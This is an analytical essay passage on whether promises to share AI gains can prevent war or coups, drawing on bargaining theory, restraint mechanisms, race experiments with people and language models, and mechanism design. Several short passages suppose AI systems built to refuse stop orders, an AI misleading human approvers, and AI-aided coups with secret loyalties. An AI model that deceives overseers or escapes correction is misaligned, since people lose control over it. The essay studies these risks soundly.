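The evidence on whether needing people would keep AI systems peaceful comes from other relationships. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not copy themselves or expect to do without the other side within a few years. Mohseni gives a less comforting example, in which most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after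 tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses had no property or courts, so this example cannot show how well legal rights would hold. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, to see how quickly the systems are becoming independent.

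## The objection that a winner would not keep its promise

If an AI company refuses to make a windfall payment it owes, a court can order the government to seize the company's assets. This works only while the government is stronger than the company. A company or state with a decisive lead could ignore the court, cancel foreigners' shares, or cut off a laggard's access to AI. Sceptics conclude that a promise to share is worth least when the winner takes the most. In the seizure condition, t, the chance that the share arrives, falls towards zero, and no promised share is then large enough to prevent a seizure. The promise is easier to get before anyone knows who will win, but signing early does not make the winner keep it.

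A laggard can foresee all this. If it expects nothing from the winner, it has no reason to hold back, and it may have a reason to attack while it still can.

### Why rational parties fight when a deal exists

War destroys wealth, so two states that agreed beforehand on its likely result could both be better off adopting that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents rational leaders from making such a deal. The absence of a world government does not fully explain it, because states would still want to avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon finds two explanations convincing.

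One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chance at 50%. Japan could not simply announce that its army was better than Russia thought, because Russia would not have believed it, and revealing Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work. A state with a secret AI capability might face the same difficulty.

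The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

Between states, the same problem arises when striking first greatly improves the odds. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100. Whichever attacks first would win the prize 70% of the time, and each would lose 5 in the fighting. Each then needs at least 65 to leave the other alone, which makes 130 in total, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself, and finds that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes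 harder to settle.

Fear of decline seems to have mattered more. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Both states would like to rely on a promise that the rising state won't exploit its future strength. But as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

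### When power shifts too fast

A rising state can try to make up for its future strength by making concessions now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this fails. Two parties share a stream of gains, and either can fight at any time to secure an expected share of everything still to come. The declining party fights if

g + δ × (B − R) < F

where g is this year's gains, δ is the discount factor (the value today of 1 received next year), B is the value of all the gains from next year on, measured next year, R is what the rising party could secure by fighting next year, and F is what the declining party can secure by fighting now. The left-hand side is the most that the rising party can credibly offer. It can hand over everything this year, but it will never accept less next year than it could get by fighting.

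Suppose the gains are 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A fight destroys a tenth of it. A party with a 50% chance of winning today expects 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 from fighting. If its chance falls to 5% next year and stays there, its rival could then secure 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 by fighting, which leaves at most 1.45 of the 10 for the declining party. Even if that party receives all of this year's gains, waiting brings it at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.45, or about 2.3. If the rival conceded only the 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 that the declining party could expect from fighting next year, waiting would bring about 1.4.

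The declining party fights in either case. Its rival also expects only 4.5 from a war today, so both would prefer a deal that reliably gave the declining party between 4.5 and 5.5. There is enough money for such a deal, but the rival will have no reason to keep paying.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the declining party's chance fell only to 35%, it could get about 4.7 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. The lowest chance that allows a deal is about 32%. A fall to 5% would also allow a deal if it happened in equal steps over five years, because the rising party could hand over nearly all the gains in the meantime, worth up to 4.9 in total. Over four years, the most it could offer would be 4.4, which is slightly too little.

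AI makes the problem harder because most of the gains would arrive after the shift in power, and a leader can promise to share later gains but can hand over only what it has now. If this year's gains were 0.1 instead of 1, the declining party would need to keep a 38% chance for a deal to work.

Powell shows that conflict over a prize nobody can divide, such as sole command, is also a commitment problem. Two parties equally likely to win a war could toss a coin for the prize instead, and each would expect 5 rather than the 4.5 that a war would bring. But the loser of the toss would rather fight than accept nothing.

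Peace can also cost too much to maintain. If each party in the example had to spend 0.06 a year on defences for as long as its rival existed, an equal share of the gains would be worth only 4.4 to it. Fighting now would be worth more, at 4.5, provided the winner could then stop spending. A laggard that had to keep up with every new AI weapon might therefore prefer to fight even if power never shifted.

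Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so history gives little reason to expect a preventive war over ordinary growth. But a sudden, decisive lead in AI would be the kind of large, rapid shift that causes war in Powell's model.

### What a decisive lead does to a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, explains why the usual penalties for breaking a promise might fail. States hold each other to their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but a state that could dominate the rest would care much less about sanctions or its reputation abroad. Its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from it.

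A country that ruled by force would still give up the goodwill it could have earned by using AI to make everyone richer. Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would restrain a leader who wanted to dominate.

In their model, a laggard holds back from striking early only if the chance that the leader will turn on it is no higher than its loss from a war now divided by its loss from domination. If it would lose 10 from a war and 100 from domination, it accepts a risk of up to 10%. In the model, a war now always prevents domination, but a laggard that might fight and still lose would accept a higher risk.

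*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Rivals could also act early by sabotaging data centres or rushing their own systems into use with little testing.

Nobody knows whether AI could provide a decisive lead over a country with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest note that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several difficult technical achievements at once. But a rival that mistakenly believed the leader was close to such a lead could still start a war.

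### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to make a narrower promise credible. The United States would promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. A country that believed the promise would have less reason to attack early, but it would still have no guarantee of receiving any of the gains.

Two things make even this promise hard to believe. A penalty that seems severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And the leaders who make the promise may change their minds or lose office before the time comes to keep it.

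A country can try to prove its intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the study of international relations and ask whether an aggressive country would also accept each one to avoid a war until it was strong enough to win.

| Kind of cost | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive country? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would damage the country's reputation if it broke it | Only if the damage outweighed the gains from domination |
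| Sunk cost | Money already spent on making AI systems follow rules | No, because the money is gone whatever the country does later |
| Installment cost | A commitment to go on paying for that research | No, because the country pays whatever else it does |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that the country gets back only by keeping its word | Only if the deposit outweighed the gains from domination |

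A sunk cost cannot show that a country is peaceful, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would pay any amount that a peaceful one would. Both kinds of country would also pay a large enough deposit, so it would not reveal which was which, but neither would then want to break its promise. If domination were worth 50 to an aggressive leader, forfeiting a deposit of 10 would still leave a gain of 40, so the deposit would have to be at least 50.

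### Restraint with the tools that exist now

Patell and Guest suggest that several weak measures might together reassure a rival. Regular diplomacy could give rivals some evidence of what American leaders want and help Washington notice when rivals were losing confidence. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave.

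The United States could also give Congress more control over the use of AI weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. But an AI attack might involve no soldiers and finish in a day, so a rule like this might not cover it. For covert action, the president can already limit notice to a small group of congressional leaders and can renew that limit after 180 days, so most of Congress might never find out.

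New rules could also alarm the rivals they were meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-designed weapons, other countries might conclude that such weapons were close.

A more ambitious approach would make domination impossible by ensuring that American AI systems either lacked the necessary abilities or refused to use them. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless-looking system might help invent a weapon that did not depend on it, or build a successor without these limits.

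### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

The deposit in the table could be made real through escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties. The leader could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack. The deposit might also be too small, since a sum equal to a year's output today would be only a tenth of a year's output once the economy had grown tenfold. And a leader strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the deposit back.

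One proposal is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips, as a deposit, in a country it has little control over. American companies could use the chips over the internet for as long as the government kept its promise, so the deposit could stay there permanently. If the government broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To recover them, the United States would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. But the arrangement would also put the chips within reach of thieves and give the host some power over American companies.

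Another option is to schedule the deposit's return for well after the leader reaches some level of AI capability. This would restrain the leader only temporarily, but rivals could use the delay to catch up or negotiate. In Powell's terms, it slows the shift in power. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI will not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though a country seems very unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

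Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival could check that nobody had removed the lock that prevents first use. Their owner might also want to fake an attack so that it could strike first, and an enemy might want to hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its location.

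The third mechanism, automatic degradation, would disable some of the leader's data centres, weapons or financial systems if the leader struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions returned automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that disabled a country's defences could leave it open to attack, which is a graver risk than the economic damage that mistaken sanctions can do. The leader might also build new systems that the penalty did not cover.

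Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like these today, and do not claim that it should.

### Confident and uncertain rivals

If a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive lead and use it to dominate, Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to make a promise of restraint credible. In their view, this might be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure, because partial reassurance may be enough.

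Uncertainty about who will lead makes a rival more likely to hold back, as the 10% limit in the earlier example shows. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. The overall risk is 7.5%, so the rival holds back. If the rival became certain that a decisive lead was possible and that the United States would gain it, the risk would rise to 30%. The United States would then have to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse was no more than 10%.

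Rivals are likely to become more certain as AI improves. Measures that are enough this year may therefore fail later, when the leader is stronger and has less reason to add new ones. This is a good reason to build the slower mechanisms early, since rivals need time to test them.

### Sharing control instead of promising to share

Power-sharing could avoid the need for trust by keeping the laggard strong enough to defend its share, so that the leader never gains sole control. In the worked example, leaving the laggard with a 35% chance of winning next year, instead of 5%, would make a deal possible. The leader would give up some of its future bargaining power, but it would still get at least 5.3, more than the 4.5 it expects from a war now. It would have this reason to agree only if it believed the laggard would otherwise fight.

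One design is joint control of computing facilities. Two rivals could place most of their advanced chips in a few shared sites, with inspectors from both sides and equipment that lets either side shut the sites down. They could instead divide the chips between their territories, so that each would keep half if the arrangement collapsed. A shared site is easier to inspect, but it is a tempting target for theft or attack, and the host country could try to seize it. The staff who run it might become powerful themselves. Dividing the chips equally would avoid some of these dangers, but it would duplicate costs and create two places to guard.

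Another design requires several parties to consent before anyone uses a system for a particularly dangerous purpose, such as designing weapons or training a more capable successor. The choice of how many must agree involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five parties. For a harmful proposal, each has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing, and for a useful one, each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If they decide independently, the results are:

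| Consents needed | Chance that a harmful use goes ahead | Chance that a useful one is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Unanimity almost rules out abuse, but it also lets any party block a useful project until the others pay it. Real parties also would not decide independently, since three might conspire against the other two, or a single persuasive AI system might mislead all five. The parties also need a physical way to stop any use they reject, because a leader that could run the system without them could ignore their votes.

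Reversible steps reduce how much each side has to trust the other at any moment. A laggard might first stop its largest training runs while keeping its data centres and staff. After the leader had delivered some benefits and admitted inspectors, the laggard could move some of its chips to a shared site. If either side cheated, the other would lose only what it gave up in the latest step. But the laggard's ability to restart loses value as the leader advances, for the same reason that cash payments unravel in Stafford and Trager's model. That ability also declines as staff leave and chips age. Small steps may also be too slow if AI capability is changing from month to month.

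All these designs can run into another commitment problem that Powell describes, in which a concession today makes the receiver stronger in the next round of bargaining. His examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed territory also had military value. A leader may likewise refuse a deal that would have satisfied the laggard, because it fears that the laggard would use the chips or veto it gained to demand more.

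### Using AI systems to bind their owners

Human leaders can change their minds, but an AI system might keep following an instruction even if its owner later wants something else. For example, a government could put an AI system in charge of payments to a rival that has fallen behind, and make the system unable to accept an order to stop. Two rivals could also let each other inspect or simulate their systems to check how they would behave before relying on them.

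*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to make credible commitments as one reason AI systems and people may miss out on deals that would benefit them all. But it also warns that the ability to make such commitments can create problems, including threats, extortion and mistaken commitments.

A device that makes promises believable makes threats believable too. A ruler could instruct an AI system to attack unless others paid, and then truthfully say that nobody could call it off. Being able to make binding commitments could also start another race, to commit first. If two parties are dividing 100 and one of them commits first to accepting no less than 60, the other does best to take the remaining 40. If each makes that commitment before learning of the other's, no division can satisfy both, and they may end up fighting.

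A commitment can also be too rigid. A system set to cut off payments after a violation might act on a false report, and if it could not correct the mistake, it might do more harm than the violation would have. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved, limiting how far systems can commit themselves, and building institutions that support trust. But people who can overrule a mistaken commitment can also use that power to escape a promise that has become inconvenient. Requiring several rival parties to approve any change would preserve some flexibility, though it would bring back the trade-off in the table above.

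Inspection is also difficult. The system that a rival examines has to be the one that the leader actually uses, and a full inspection could reveal how to copy it. Monitoring that protects secrets, which Hammond and colleagues also recommend studying, would help prevent copying. The commitment would also have to survive every upgrade. Patell and Guest warn that a method for fixing the behaviour of all later systems could make errors harder to correct, and that somebody could use it to lock in malicious aims.

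### Seizing power at home

A government may keep every promise it made abroad and still lose power to a small group inside the country. Powell finds that the same inequality explains coups in some models of domestic politics. In those models, a temporarily strong group seizes power because it doesn't trust its rivals to keep sharing once they recover.

AI could put several people in that position. An executive might have sole access to a powerful model for six months before competitors catch up, and a president might control a new AI-run military force in the last year of a term. Unlike a laggard facing a rising rival, these people are ahead, but they have a reason to act before they lose their lead.

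The winners might also need few helpers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. Rulers have had a reason to share wealth with the soldiers and officials they depended on, but a group whose AI systems did those jobs would lose that reason.

Suppose that a successful coup is worth 100 to its leaders, that failure is worth −50 because they go to prison, and that the attempt itself subtracts 5 either way. If they depend on human soldiers and have a 10% chance of success, trying is worth 10 − 45 − 5 = −40, and the rest of the country need not give them anything to deter them. If AI raises the chance to 60%, trying is worth 60 − 20 − 5 = 35, and the rest of the country would have to give this small group more than a third of everything at stake.

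An ordinary public dividend would fall far short of that. Under Sanders's proposed fund, a president or an AI executive would receive about $1,000 a year, the same as everyone else. Much larger private payments might deter some people, and courts could enforce them as long as no coup took place. But they would reward whoever was best placed to threaten the country, which would give others a reason to seek the same power. Payments would also do little to deter a leader who feared prosecution after leaving office.

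Measures that reduce the chance of success therefore matter more here than a share of the wealth. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to help with a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to important capabilities for more than one group. If such measures brought the chance of success back to 10%, the attempt would again be worth −40, even if the leaders were paid nothing. Wider access gives thieves and saboteurs more opportunities, but this risk is smaller if the extra people can inspect the system's instructions and records, or block a dangerous use, without being able to copy the model.

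## Is a guaranteed share worth more than a chance at everything?

Even if everyone trusts a promise to share, a party has to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning everything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that the United States and China would each value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Both could then gain by agreeing beforehand that the winner will share.

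Whether a guaranteed share is worth more than a chance at everything depends on what the parties want. If the gains from AI are enormous, a small share would give someone most of what they need for a comfortable life, but even half may be worth very little to someone who wants to rule.

### The smallest share a party would accept

Economists call a dislike of gambles risk aversion. In one standard formula, a party values a share s of the prize at s^(1 − g), where s runs from 0 to 1 and g measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Half the prize is worth 50% as much as the whole at g = 0, and about 71% as much at g = 0.5.

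A party that wins everything with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing, values that gamble at p. A sure share is worth the same when s^(1 − g) = p, so for any g below 1

smallest acceptable share = p^(1 / (1 − g))

At g = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 20% chance of everything is worth as much as a guaranteed 4% share, and a 50% chance is worth as much as a guaranteed 25% share. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim holds whenever g is above 0, because the smallest acceptable share is then less than p. The table leaves out the costs of racing and assumes everyone trusts the promise.

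| g | Share worth a 20% chance | Share worth a 50% chance | Share worth an 80% chance | Two evenly matched parties need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 3% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 25% | 64% | 50% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| −1 | 45% | 71% | 89% | 141% |

A party with a negative g gets less than half the value from half the prize. If g is −1, it gets only a quarter, and no division can satisfy two such parties.

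At g = 0, a party has no dislike of gambles, so a sure share has no insurance value and the parties can gain only by avoiding the costs and dangers of the race. If racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, two evenly matched parties each value the race at 42.5% of the prize. A deal could give each of them that much and still leave 15% to divide. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect rivals to sabotage each other. If sabotage destroyed half of the prize, an even chance of winning the rest would be worth 25% of the original, so even a party at g = 0 would prefer a sure 30%.

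Risk aversion could make possible some bargains that seemed impossible earlier. When value was linear, two parties that each put their chance of winning at 0.6 needed more than the whole prize between them. At g = 0.5, each accepts 36%, or 72% in total. If striking first would give each a 0.7 chance of winning, each accepts 49%, or 98% in total, so a bargain is still just possible.

However, a promise that might not be kept is also a gamble. At g = 0.5, a party with a 20% chance of winning everything would accept a guaranteed 4%, but it needs a promise of 16% if it sees a 50% chance of being paid. For a risk-neutral party (g = 0), the same doubt doubles the share it needs, from 20% to 40%. Risk-averse parties accept smaller shares, but doubt increases the share they need by a larger factor.

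### Why the bargain has to come first

Insurance is worth most when nobody knows who will win. At g = 0.5, the part of the prize left over after both sides receive their smallest acceptable shares is 2p(1 − p), where p is the leader's chance. That is 50% of the prize for evenly matched parties, 32% when the leader has an 80% chance and 2% when it has a 99% chance. Once the winner is certain, nothing is left over, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share. (Whether an earlier promise would still hold is a separate problem.)

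They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep their chance of gaining it.

Overconfidence can rule out an early bargain even between risk-averse parties. If the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the laggard thinks it has a 50% chance, then at g = 0.5 they would need guaranteed shares of 81% and 25%, which add up to 106% of the prize.

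### Does a larger prize make sharing easier?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that sharing should strongly benefit even the leader because the prize will be so large. In their example, 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

The formula above only partly supports this argument, because it doesn't include the size of the prize. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, a party with g = 0.5 would still want a quarter of the total in exchange for giving up an even chance of winning everything.

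The size of the prize matters much more if g is above 1, because the value of wealth then has a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a figure of 1.4. Losing everything would be infinitely bad at that figure, so the calculation has to let the loser keep something. If a loser keeps its current wealth, and that wealth is 1% of the prize, a party with an even chance of winning would accept a guaranteed total of 3.9% of the prize. If the prize is ten times larger, so that current wealth is only 0.1% of it, the party would accept about 0.5%. But the 1.4 figure may poorly describe a government competing for military strength.

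*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. Enormous wealth might lead people to focus on the desires that are hardest to satisfy. Someone who has bought every comfort could turn to a project that can always use more money.

The smallest share worth accepting then depends heavily on what the loser keeps. A founder might need 1% of the prize for a safe and comfortable life, which is worth 50 points. Each further 1% goes to an unlimited ambition and is worth half a point. If losing the race meant losing everything, the founder would trade an even chance of winning for a guaranteed share of slightly less than 1%. If the founder would be comfortable even after losing, only the ambition is at stake, and the smallest acceptable share rises to just over half.

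Abundance may not remove everyone's motive to seize power. A guaranteed share of the wealth insures against poverty, but a founder who is already rich doesn't need that insurance. A state that fears conquest has more to insure, but it needs a guarantee of its safety as well as a share of the wealth.

Decision-makers may also have different interests from the people they represent. An investor with small stakes in many companies can absorb the loss of any one of them, so managers who act for such investors should have a g close to 0. Citizens might prefer a guaranteed share while their ruler expects to lose office after a compromise and become a hero after a victory.

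### When one party's gain is another's loss

Two rivals can both satisfy their wants for comfort, health and safety, but not for rank or rule over each other. If a party subtracts the value of its rival's share from the value of its own, an even split is worth 0. An even gamble is also worth 0, because the chance of winning exactly offsets the chance of losing. This is true at every g, and two such parties always need exactly 100% of the prize between them.

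These parties also gain nothing from removing the danger of the race, because they count a disaster that leaves both with nothing as a draw. Each prefers that draw to the other's victory, a stronger enmity than any in the standard race models. Real governments presumably also want their people to survive, so few would be this extreme. But even a weaker rivalry makes a bargain harder. At g = 0.5, a party that counts its rival's share as a loss, with half the weight of its own share, needs a guaranteed share of about 40% to give up an even chance of winning, up from 25% without rivalry.

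Ideologies can conflict in a similar way even if neither side cares about rank. *Convergence and Compromise* describes two people who both value worship but have different gods. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

Unlimited wants don't always prevent a deal. In another of the essay's examples, one group would be satisfied with an ideal society in the Milky Way, and another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. The first could keep the Milky Way and leave the rest to the second, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The gains from a deal are likely to be much smaller if both groups' wants grow in proportion to their resources and each wants to use those resources in its own very specific way.

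Parties can also gain if some of their goals overlap. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who have both private and shared goals, and who could all benefit by moving resources from the private goals to the shared ones. Suppose that each 1% of the prize is worth 1 point to a party that spends it on itself, but 0.6 points to each party if either spends it on a common project, such as ending a disease. Half the prize spent privately is worth 50 points, and so is an even chance of taking everything for private use. If both parties put their halves into the common project, each gets 60 points, so they prefer this deal to the gamble even at g = 0. Each would do better still by spending its own half privately while the other contributes, so the deal would have to bind them both.

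AI systems could have either kind of want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended AI preferences take few resources to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns the AI into an adversary.

### A race between people

The theory shows what people would have to want for sharing to work, but we need evidence to know whether they want it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them at random to play the role of companies in a technological race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

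In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each player also earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

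The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

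The winner-takes-all prize helps to explain why danger didn't deter people more, because it made taking a little risk very tempting even when taking a lot was ruinous. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 7 each. But if one of the safe players switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and would expect about 99 units.

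Before the race, each player also chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a sure 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The most common choice was a coin toss between 20 and 44. This implies a g of roughly 0.7 to 1.2 if people considered only the money in the gamble, so many should have found a sure share attractive. But a player's choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

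The rival's last move was a much better predictor, as the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had done so. The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had just chosen Safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to choose it less often. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

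The experiment suggests that a cautious person may still race if a rival does. It can't show whether sharing the gains would have stopped the players from racing, because nobody offered them a share.

A small rule change would test this. The players would split the prize equally whoever won, but the winner would still risk losing its own earnings. At the 90% level, switching to Unsafe for one round would then reduce a careful player's expected earnings from 59 to about 54. At the 10% level, it would raise them slightly, to 59.7, because Unsafe also pays more in each round. Sharing the prize would therefore remove the reason to race only where the risk of Unsafe outweighed its higher pay.

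Even that experiment would be weak evidence about heads of state or company founders. The prize was £2, the session took about 20 minutes, and the average player was 28. Players could not gain lasting power over other people and did not have to fear conquest. Unlike typical volunteers, many leaders and founders also spent years seeking power or taking large risks to get where they are.

### The same race between language models

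*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time in the same rounds.

A model whose average was close to the human average could still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly cautious patterns in 95% of its races.

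How much risk the models took depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. The model results therefore reveal more about how well a model follows a description than about any lasting preference of its own. If governments or companies used such models to negotiate, whoever wrote the instructions could largely decide how much risk the models took.

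The models may not have fully understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Larger models might do better. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

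### What would show which wants dominate

Real choices could separate these wants better than either experiment. One test is to offer a party a deal that raises its share from 10 to 20 and its rival's from 10 to 40. A party that wants comfort or resources should accept, and one that mainly wants rank should refuse. A choice between a sure 40% and an even chance of everything would then separate a want for comfort from an unlimited want for resources, because only a party that wants comfort should take the sure 40%. Offering the same income with and without the right to make decisions could show how much a party wants control.

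Companies and governments sometimes face choices like these. A founder may accept a much lower price for a company in order to keep control through a majority of the votes, and a government may protect its rank by rejecting a trade deal that would help a rival more. The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth suggests that more money for themselves matters little to them, but it doesn't show whether they would accept less say over how AI develops.

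The parties' own statements about their willingness to take risks are weaker evidence. A party that seems willing to gamble can demand a larger share, so even a cautious one has a reason to sound reckless.

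## Can rules be written that every party will join and obey?

A scheme for sharing the gains from AI has to work even though each party knows things about itself that the others can't check, such as how strong it is or how much it wants the gains. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which schemes can work when parties have private information like this.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties report or do into shares, payments and duties. Economists usually want it to meet four conditions. Each party should do at least as well by joining as by staying out (the participation constraint). No party should gain by misreporting what it knows or wants (incentive compatibility). The mechanism should need no money from outside (budget balance). And the parties should never miss a deal that would benefit them all (efficiency).

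The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check every possible set of rules one by one. A trusted clerk could replace any negotiation in which each party follows its best strategy. The clerk would ask each party for its secret, work out what that party would have done in the negotiation, and put the result into effect. If a party could gain by lying to the clerk, it could also have gained by acting differently in the negotiation, so its strategy would not have been the best one. So if no scheme with honest reports can meet a set of demands, no form of negotiation can either.

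### Hidden valuations

Suppose a leader wants to pay a laggard to close its AI programme. Only the laggard knows what the programme is worth to it, and only the leader knows what it would gain from the closure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study this kind of sale between one seller and one buyer. They prove that no mechanism can meet all four demands if the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap, which means neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile.

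The laggard has a reason to overstate what its programme is worth, and the leader has a reason to understate what it would pay. To make honesty the better choice, the scheme has to give each side roughly what it could have gained by lying. Together these rewards exceed the gains from the deal, so the deal cannot fund them.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two sides made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no deal as 0. But this would require an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6, as much as the deals are worth. Without that subsidy, the best mechanism allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of 1/6, because the 44% of worthwhile deals that the parties miss are the ones with the least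 to gain.

In a simple bargaining game, a leader offers to pay a laggard to close its programme. Each side names a price, and if the leader's is higher they trade at the midpoint. A laggard whose programme is worth 0.5 will ask for about 0.58, and a leader who values the closure at 0.7 will offer 0.55. They make no deal, although any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have suited both.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes international agreements among the negotiations that private information can obstruct. But the theorem doesn't apply to all of them. If everyone knows that the laggard's value is below 0.4 and the leader's is above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always works and nobody has to reveal anything. A race that both sides know to be extremely dangerous might be like this, because each can be sure that the other would also gain from a deal.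 Private information is the greatest obstacle when the parties can't tell whether the danger is large enough to make a deal worthwhile. The theorem also assumes that the two sides' values are independent and that both sides are risk-neutral.

### Why equal ownership helps

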